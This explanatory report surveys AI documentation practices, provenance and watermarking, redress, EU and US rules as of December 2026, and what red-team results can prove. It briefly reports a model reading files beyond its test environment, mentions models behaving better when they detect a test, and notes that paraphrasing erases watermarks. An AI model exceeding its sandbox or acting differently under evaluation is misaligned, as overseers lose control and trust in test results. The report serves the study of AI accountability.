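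Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* describes a pilot for the ranking of Instagram feeds. The system card opens with a diagram of the whole system. Readers can click through to the model card of each component, or to a summary of parts that involve no machine learning, such as human review. They can also follow an example input through each step and change it to see what happens. A similar walkthrough for a benefits system could let a welfare adviser enter a fruit picker's income and see at which step the claim fails.

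Procope and colleagues warned that someone has to revise the card whenever a component changes, and that a detailed diagram could help an attacker. They suggested giving different readers different levels of detail, which leaves open how much a refused claimant would get to see.

A model card may not cover the product that runs on the model. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that Google had published a model card for PaLM 2 but, at the time of writing, not for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), businesses that build on other companies' models need to know a model's risks in the setting where they use it, but the developer's card describes only the model.

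For large language models, "system card" has come to mean a long safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in 2023, drew on both earlier formats. It covered use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and compared an early version of the model with the one OpenAI released after adding safeguards. It also described more than 50 outside experts who had tested the model. OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that the group leaned towards people with higher education or industry experience. Readers can infer from this which harms the testers were likely to overlook.

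Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two products have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a card that described only the weights could not distinguish them. The card covers seven areas, from cyber-attacks to the model's own welfare, and discloses that during outside testing the model exploited a weakness to read files beyond its test environment. It devotes about seven pages in total to bias, political even-handedness and elections, and about 40 to capabilities. A public agency choosing a model to screen claims would probably want a card that gave much more space to those first three topics than to capabilities.

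### The history of a dataset

A dataset's provenance record should show where the data came from, which licence covers it, whether the people in it consented, and any changes made since. It can help trace harms such as the use of private photographs without permission or a bias that a model learned from old decisions.

The history of changes may be the most revealing part of a provenance record. If someone cleaned the agency's old claims by deleting every file with a blank month in its income history, it would look like routine tidying to a programmer. But it would also remove many seasonal workers, who earn nothing for months at a time, and leave the model with few examples of eligible claimants with irregular incomes. If no one recorded the deletion, an investigator could study the remaining files for weeks without learning what was missing.

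*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) tried to reconstruct such histories. Legal and AI experts traced 1,858 text datasets from their original sources, such as web pages or text written by another model, to the 44 existing collections that developers download. These collections are used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a task. The experts' software produces a "data provenance card" for any selection of the datasets.

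Bundling datasets into a collection can leave gaps in the provenance record, since a developer may see the collection's licence but not the terms attached to each dataset. Consent is harder to track than a licence because people can withdraw it. If a claimant asks the agency to delete her file, a good record will show which datasets contain it and which models were trained on them. Deleting the file from those datasets is straightforward, but removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

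### The lineage of a model

Most developers now build on existing models by fine-tuning one, merging several, or using distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of another. A lineage record lists the earlier models from which a model was built. It can show, for instance, that three agencies in different states bought screening models based on the same original, so that when one agency finds a fault, the others know to look for it.

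Distillation makes a model's origins hard to trace because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this a "hidden heritage problem" in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A developer who uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, often cannot tell whether it refuses certain requests because of its makers' choices or because of an older system that supplied its training examples. The paper examines the cards of 500 popular open-weight models and finds that developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard form.

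A proposed "safety card" would include a section on a model's heritage. Developers would name the base model and every other model that supplied training text, examples to imitate or feedback on answers, even if they copied none of its weights. They would also estimate how much of the training data came from each. A model used only to score the finished product on a benchmark would go in a separate category, because it had no influence on the training.

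The provenance record can break each time someone modifies a model and uploads the result. The uploader may omit the old card or copy it unchanged, which can be worse. Safety test results for the original model do not carry over to the modified one, since a little further training can weaken or remove safeguards. Chae and colleagues therefore limit every safety finding in their template to one release and tell later developers to run the tests again. They also suggest that card writers sign their cards cryptographically and that hosting sites pass heritage information along automatically. Either measure would make a gap in the record easier to spot, but a developer who secretly distilled a competitor's model would still have strong reason not to disclose it.

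### Marks on generated content

A person who finds a fake video of herself online usually doesn't know who made it. Marks on generated content can at least link the video to the tool that produced it, which gives her a company to complain to and investigators a lead.

C2PA, a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, records a file's origin and edits in signed metadata. When a program creates a picture or video, it writes a manifest that states which tool made the file, when, and with what edits. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the content, and signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature to see who issued the manifest and recalculate the hash to see whether the content still matches. If someone later edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software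 can add a new manifest that refers to the old one.

The signature identifies who vouched for the statements, but they can still be false. Someone could point a camera that signs its photographs at a screen showing a deepfake and obtain a genuine signature on a misleading picture. The record is also easily lost, because screenshots don't copy the metadata and some websites strip it when they compress uploads. A missing manifest is weak evidence that a picture is fake, since many authentic pictures have none.

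A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In one method for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two random halves before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and the software nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured halves. In a passage of 200 tokens, about 100 would be favoured by chance, and 140 or more would be favoured less than once in 100 million passages. In a passage of 20 tokens, 14 or more, the same proportion, would be favoured by chance about 6% of the time, so short watermarked messages are hard to identify.

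Paraphrasing the text with another model can erase this kind of watermark, because it replaces the word choices that carry the signal. Heavy cropping or editing can damage watermarks in pictures. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off, so those most determined to do harm may be the least likely to leave one. Developers can combine the two methods by having a watermark point to a stored copy of the signed manifest, so that someone can recover the manifest after a website has stripped the metadata. Even then, the watermark identifies only the tool, and an investigator would need the company's logs to find the person who used it.

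### How documentation should change behaviour

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 22 empirical studies (eight papers counted as both) and found four ways documentation might improve how organisations manage AI.

The simplest way a model card helps is by informing the next user. For example, an agency manager who reads that the model wrongly refuses 11% of seasonal workers can send their claims straight to caseworkers. Documentation can also help people with different jobs work together, because a lawyer, a data scientist and a caseworker who share a card can argue about the same cut-off score. The card is often only a starting point, since many practitioners skim documentation and then arrange a meeting.

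Writing a card may also prompt its author to think about ethics. A developer who has to describe possible harms might realise that a refusal can leave someone without a home. Cards can also improve working habits in general. People who must justify their choices may choose more carefully, new staff can learn from past mistakes, and auditors get evidence about decisions that they could not reconstruct from the model.

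Winecoff and Bogen caution that there is little direct evidence that documentation leads to these results, and they describe how each route can fail. The people who write documentation often do not benefit from it. An agency that buys a model from another company may be unable to question the engineers who built it. An engineer may record a danger but have no power to delay the release.

These methods work mainly through people who build, buy or inspect AI systems. A claimant who reads that 13% of refusals are wrong still doesn't know whether hers was, so she needs someone to review her case.

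### From complaint to correction

A redress system takes a complaint through intake, triage, investigation and remedy, then uses the complaint to correct the AI system that caused the harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a redress system outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. One run by a company should also be based on engagement and dialogue with the people it is meant to serve.

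At intake, accessibility matters most. People have to know the channel exists, and the agency has to help those who face barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal. The refusal letter should explain in plain words that a model scored the claim, and offer a telephone number as well as a web form. The clerk who takes the complaint should record the model's version and the claim's score, because an investigator may be unable to reproduce the decision without them.

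Triage means sorting complaints by urgency and type. A claimant who faces eviction next week should go ahead of one who is owed a small correction. Sorting can also reveal a pattern in who complains. Suppose 30 eligible claimants complain in the first month and 12 of them are seasonal workers. Seasonal workers make up 8% of eligible claimants, so one would expect two or three if complaints were spread evenly. A clerk who records each person's work pattern could spot this within weeks, but a clerk who files every complaint under "income query" would miss it. Predictability requires a published procedure with an expected time for each stage.

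The investigator should then run the claim again on the same version of the model and compare the result with the legal rules. For the process to be legitimate, people must be able to trust the investigator, so the manager who bought the model cannot fill that role. To be equitable, the process must give the claimant reasonable access to information and advice. The agency has the logs, the model card and a legal department, while the claimant may have only a letter. Access to her own score and a free session with a welfare adviser would reduce this imbalance.

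A remedy should repair the harm done. For a wrongful refusal, that means paying the missing $3,000 and perhaps the late fees on the claimant's rent. The agency should tell claimants how their cases are progressing and publish enough about its overall record for outsiders to judge whether the channel works. It should not make payment conditional on a promise to stay silent, because that would keep other claimants from learning what happened.

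Correcting the system is a separate decision, which an agency may be tempted to avoid. If only those 30 claimants ever complain, it can settle their cases for $90,000 and leave the other 370 with combined losses of $1.11 million. Continuous learning, in the UN's sense, would mean looking for the common cause and changing the cut-off or retraining the model. Dialogue with claimants should also shape the complaints process. They might point out, for example, that a 28-day deadline is too short for someone who spends the harvest season away from home.

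### Appeals, collective complaints and flaw reports

An individual appeal reviews whether one decision was right. It can get a claimant her money, but the appeals officer usually sees only one file and may have no power to order changes to the model. A collective complaint can challenge the model itself. A welfare organisation could gather 40 similar refusals, show that most involve seasonal work, and ask the agency to reopen every such case, including those of people who never complained. The Medicaid claimants in Idaho challenged a whole budget formula this way. But claimants have to find one another, agree to share private records and often wait years for a result.

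Researchers can report a flaw in an AI system before it harms anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) defines a "flaw" as any condition or behaviour that could let a system breach a safety or security policy or produce other undesirable effects, whether or not it has caused harm. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A researcher who finds that the benefits model gives lower scores to people who have recently moved has found a flaw. If the agency then refuses an eligible person because of that flaw, the refusal is an incident.

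Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and many researchers did not know which channels existed. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. People who discover flaws want a short form, while those who must fix them want detail, such as which version of a model was involved and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product.

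The scope of reporting channels is also an obstacle to reporting harms to outsiders. Three of the four developer channels in the comparison were for vulnerabilities, a term that mostly comes from software security. A wrongful refusal involves no attacker, so a researcher might struggle to find a form for reporting it.

A flaw may also affect several companies' models, and the researcher then has to file a separate report with each company. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting form, to reduce this work. It accepts every kind of flaw and incident, shows further questions based on the first few answers, and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. They developed it with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to labels,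 so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. They also want legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, since some may otherwise keep quiet for fear of being sued.

A flaw report does not itself get claimants any money, however, and the developer who receives it may not know who they are. A report on the benefits model would also have to reach the agency, because only the agency can reopen their claims.

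## What laws and public pledges require in December 2026

Most of the practices described so far began as proposals that were voluntary for developers. The European Union (EU) and several American states have since made some of them compulsory, mainly for the companies that build the largest general-purpose models. The EU has also passed rules for systems like the benefits model, but the main duties under those rules don't start until December 2027.

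| Rule | What it asks for | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Model documentation; public summary of training data | Binding | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial testing; incident reports | Binding | As above |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
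| EU AI Act: generated content | Machine-readable marking | Binding | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Documentation, data checks, logs, human oversight | Binding | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act: individual rights | Complaint to an authority; explanation of some decisions | Binding | 2 August 2026, with limits described below |
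| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Binding | Enacted 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Standards for independent verifiers | Voluntary | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence of auditors | Binding on auditors | 1 January 2029 |
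| Virginia HB 797 | Study of auditor licensing | No duty on developers | Bill possible in early 2027 |
| White House pledges | External auditor, internal controls, board review | Voluntary | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model. The developer must give this documentation to regulators on request, and must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the training data, written to a template from the AI Office, which supervises these models. A photographer may learn from the summary that a developer copied a certain website, but not whether the data included her pictures.

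Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing (in effect, red-teaming) and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. It lets a developer's own staff do the testing. Under the code of practice, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, unless their model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

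Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says such codes have "limited legal effect". They create no presumption that a company has obeyed the law, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. According to the law firm Cobalt, the AI Office has also drawn up another voluntary code, on how to do the marking. A new ban also took effect on 2 December, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It extends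 to general image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Unlike most of the Act, this rule is meant mainly to protect outsiders, since the person in a fake nude has usually never used the tool that made it.

A model that helps decide who receives public benefits counts as high-risk under the Act. Its developer will have to document it, examine the training data for bias and build in logging, and the agency using it will have to assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, the developer would assess its own work, because the only listed high-risk uses that can require an outside assessor are biometric ones such as face recognition.

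If the agency starts using the model before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design, the deadline is even later, on 2 August 2030.

One part of the amendment could help sooner, because it now lets developers and agencies use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to look for bias when no other data will do, subject to strict safeguards. The sample model card for the benefits screener had no results for disabled claimants because old files seldom mentioned disability. An agency in the EU now has a clearer legal basis for filling that gap, but the amendment expressly creates no obligation to do so for systems outside the high-risk rules.

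Two articles give rights directly to individuals. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national supervisory authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article provides no right to compensation. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system.

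Both articles have applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a claimant could insist on an explanation before then. She could complain now, but the duties her agency is most likely to neglect haven't begun either.

### The American states

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report covering its intended uses, restrictions on use, the results of risk assessments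 and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment but sets no minimum amount of it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Both kinds are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will have to rely on the office's anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties.

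SB 53 would not cover the wrongful benefit refusals. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 400 claimants lost $1.2 million in total, far below the threshold. Even larger losses wouldn't qualify, because the incident must also involve mass-casualty weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or a model escaping control.

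New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the Act's main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that penalties are limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

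Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill's wording, compares the new auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances. Like SB 53, the Illinois law centres on catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant without examining how its model treats people who apply for jobs or benefits.

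There is now an audit mandate, but the states have not settled who is qualified to do the audits. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organisations", with working groups to help identify safety standards. The scheme starts on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law.

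From 1 January 2029, another California law, AB 1405, will require auditors to join a public register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls that state law requires for an AI system. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from examining their own work, and from taking on an audit if a financial or personal tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The audit fee doesn't count as such a tie, so the audited company can still pay its auditor. The law also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the ban on taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

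Every audit report under AB 1405 must state the audit's limits, including any important gaps in access. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports on frontier systems usually left out such limits. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The public register will list the auditors and their procedures, but not their findings.

California has separate laws on provenance. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' legislative digest. Another law will require large online platforms to identify AI-generated content, and makers of phones and cameras to let users embed provenance data in their pictures, according to *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together*, a Tech Policy Press article from the organisation that sponsored the law.

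### The White House pledges

The federal government has mostly avoided mandates. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported in June that the administration was relying on voluntary cooperation from developers. In September the administration reached an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

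The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies that signed it: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

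The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has kept this part of its promise, even if the audit takes three years. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators by November, so the other four companies may have to do more to meet the pledge.

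### Arguments for and against mandates

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of SB 53. Lawmakers who write rules too early may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address this, SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. Even if the law prevents little harm at first, it should give later lawmakers better information.

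Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Those are large gaps in a policy of verification. For now, the law is much stronger on publishing claims than on having anyone test them, which is why the Illinois audits matter. Some of the report's contributors also have a stake in the outcome, because one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

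*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so the law should begin by making companies disclose what they do and holding them to what they disclose.

The EU's own lawmakers provide the strongest evidence that compliance is costly and standards are immature. When they postponed the high-risk rules, they explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Starting on time risked a significant rise in costs. A developer without a standard may pay for tests that a regulator later rejects. AB 1405 also allows for missing standards by directing auditors to follow recognised ones "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

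New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

President Trump objects to states setting their own AI rules. His executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the "onerous" ones, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had missed its deadline. Anthropic also preferred a federal law to a patchwork, but it backed SB 53, arguing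 that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Business groups including the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53.

The conflict between state laws looks smaller than the order implies, at least for frontier models. New York has moved towards California's approach, and California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Illinois does differ in requiring an annual audit, but a company could meet that requirement without breaking the other states' laws. The objection about standards is harder to answer, because an audit against vague criteria can be expensive and still settle very little. But delay also does harm, and in the case of the EU's high-risk rules it harms people like the 400 claimants, who had no part in the decision to wait.

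### Where the rules are weakest

Redress gets the least support of the five practices. Developers of the largest models must publish something close to a system card in California and carry out adversarial testing in the EU. The EU's training-data summary and marking rules support provenance records, and the Illinois mandate supports external audits. The new rights for people who have been harmed are a complaint that carries no right to compensation, an explanation that may be unavailable until the high-risk rules begin, and a Californian reporting channel whose public submissions the state need not read. None of these provisions requires anyone to reopen a wrongful refusal or repay the $3,000.

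Claimants can still use older remedies, such as benefit appeals and discrimination law, and the EU's separate rules for online platforms provide for independent dispute bodies. But the new laws do little to connect a benefit appeal to the developer of the AI system involved.

External audit is also weak outside the companies building frontier AI. Apart from narrower measures such as New York City's law on hiring tools, the audit rules described here apply to a handful of very large companies and mostly address catastrophic risks. A small firm that sells a benefits screener to a state agency would fall below the thresholds in SB 53.

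Affected communities have little formal part in revising the rules. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider input from stakeholders. The law lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but not claimants or welfare advisers, though they could try to take part.

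## What a clean test, a disclosure or an audit opinion can prove in theory

The new laws mostly require developers to test their models, publish what they find or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. Probability and economic theory can show how much these steps could reveal about the 400 wrongful refusals, even if everyone followed the rules.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose an auditor picks 150 of the agency's 20,000 claims at random and asks caseworkers to decide each one again. The model wrongly refused 2% of all claims, so each pick has a 98% chance of not being a wrongful refusal. The chance that the sample contains no wrongful refusals is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

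Finding out who suffers from the errors is harder. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 claimants are seasonal workers who moved in the past year. They include the 400 eligible people in the developer's test results and 100 who did not qualify. The model wrongly refused 100 of the eligible workers. A random sample of 150 claims would include only about four from this group, and would have a 47% chance of missing all 100 errors. The auditor would need about 600 random claims for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling from the group itself would take only 14 claims to reach the same chance, but someone would first have to suspect that the model was failing this group.

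A clean sample also only puts an upper limit on the error rate. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For 150 claims that limit is 2%, so a clean result would not rule out nearly 400 wrongful refusals among the 20,000.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean red-team result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and responds harmfully to a share pᵤ of prompts with the hypothesis that it is acceptably safe and does so for a smaller share, pₛ. The testers run n prompts and see no harmful responses.

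An unsafe model gets through any one prompt without harm with probability 1 − pᵤ. If the prompts are independent, it gets through all n with probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ. For a safe model, the probability is (1 − pₛ)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = ((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety. In the table below, the safe model does harm half as often as the unsafe one.

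| Harm rate if unsafe, and if safe | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.005 | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.001, 0.0005 | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.0001, 0.00005 | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.00001, 0.000005 | 1.00 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The figure of 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. If the harm were as common as in the top row, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was unsafe would lower that to about 7% after a clean run. If the harm were ten times rarer, the same result would lower it only to 44%.

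Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any one result could shift belief within a given testing budget. If an unsafe model does harm less than about once in 72,000 prompts, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that the model being tested is unsafe. Kaur does not claim to know which harms are that rare, but for any that are, developers would need another kind of evidence.

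A single failure outweighs any clean result only when the harm is rare. At the rates in the top row, 520 prompts should draw about five harmful responses from an unsafe model and two or three from a safe one, so seeing only one is evidence that the model is the safe one. Testers who can reproduce that failure have still proved that the model is capable of it, while no number of clean results could prove a model incapable of it.

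The formula holds only if the prompts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one of these will probably pass the others. As a rough correction, Kaur divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the agency's red team had written its 300 seasonal claims from 12 templates, 25 from each, a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 88 independent claims.

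Published figures have the same problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

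The test prompts must also resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. If every test claim came from someone with a settled address, a clean result would be no evidence of how the model handles claims from people who had moved. Kaur found that two popular sets of test prompts had little in common with ordinary chatbot conversations. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

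### Why a high attack success rate can be weak evidence

Human red teams usually adapt their attempts to what they have learned from earlier ones. If an expert's hundredth attempt builds on the previous 99, all 100 count as one trial. Kaur therefore applies the formula to whole campaigns. The formula needs the probability q₁ that a campaign makes an unsafe model fail and the probability q₀ that it makes an acceptable model fail.

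Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. If a campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). At the harm rates in the table's second row, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. If q₀ is also 90%, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and finding nothing leaves the odds unchanged. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that figure alone can't show whether a campaign's results are informative.

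At the benefits agency, a tester could get a 90% refusal rate by leaving a required document out of every claim, but a sound model would refuse those claims too. The red team avoided this mistake in its 300 pairs because caseworkers had confirmed beforehand that every claim deserved approval.

To estimate q₁, a team has to try its methods on a model known to have the fault. The developer could train a copy of the benefits model to refuse seasonal workers, then see how often testers who hadn't been told about the fault found it. This would overstate the team's ability to find the fault if the real model behaved better whenever it detected a test. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur's figures for campaigns are illustrative and were not measured from any real red team.

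### When two attack success rates can be compared

An agency choosing between two vendors might want to compare their attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often mean little. A fair comparison needs what they call conceptual coherence (the underlying quantities are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for).

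Chouldechova and colleagues use an earlier study of attacks on the language model Llama 2 to show how coherence can fail. In that study, one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 responses to each prompt and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the other sampled only one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The first method may therefore have scored higher only because it had more tries. In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues got high scores just by repeating unaltered prompts.

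Validity can fail even when both systems face identical attacks, because the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked) makes mistakes. Let α be the share of attacks that truly succeed. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In an example from the paper, half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of real successes against one system and wrongly counted 16% of failures, but had rates of 90% and 30% for the other. A judge might differ in this way because one system writes longer responses, or has an unusual way of refusing.

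The prompts may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of attacks and found one that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules on political activity for only one of the ten prompts meant to test those rules. A system that answers such questions may get a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

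Differences between scores can also arise by chance. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The agency should therefore treat a vendor's score of 5% as better than a rival's 9% only if the test was large enough and both systems faced the same claims, had the same number of attempts and were scored equally well. A team that only wants examples of failure doesn't need to meet these conditions, because even one eligible fruit picker whom the model refuses is worth investigating, whatever the percentage.

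### Why silence should look bad, and why it may not

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who know a product's quality and can prove it at no cost will publish their test results even if no law requires it. They reasoned that buyers will otherwise assume the worst.

In a simple example, four vendors sell benefits models that wrongly refuse 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of claims. If all four stay silent, an agency can only assume the average, 3.75%, for each. The best vendor gains by publishing its 1%. The average for the other three is then 4.7%, so the vendor at 2% publishes too. That leaves an average of 6%, and the vendor at 4% follows. The agency now knows that the only silent vendor is the worst. Economists call this "unraveling".

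*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result, including that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. Harm to outsiders undermines that assumption. An agency that looked only at its budget might prefer the vendor at 8%, because the agency records unpaid benefits as savings. The best vendor would then gain nothing by publishing, so the process would never start.

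The argument also assumes that sellers know how good their products are. A developer that has never tested its model on seasonal workers has no results to disclose about them, and a buyer cannot tell whether the developer has no results or is hiding them. Requiring developers to publish every result could leave buyers with even less information. Dranove and Jin describe models in which firms respond to such a rule by doing less research, as a drug company might limit its studies of side effects. A law can avoid this by requiring developers to run the tests as well as publish the results.

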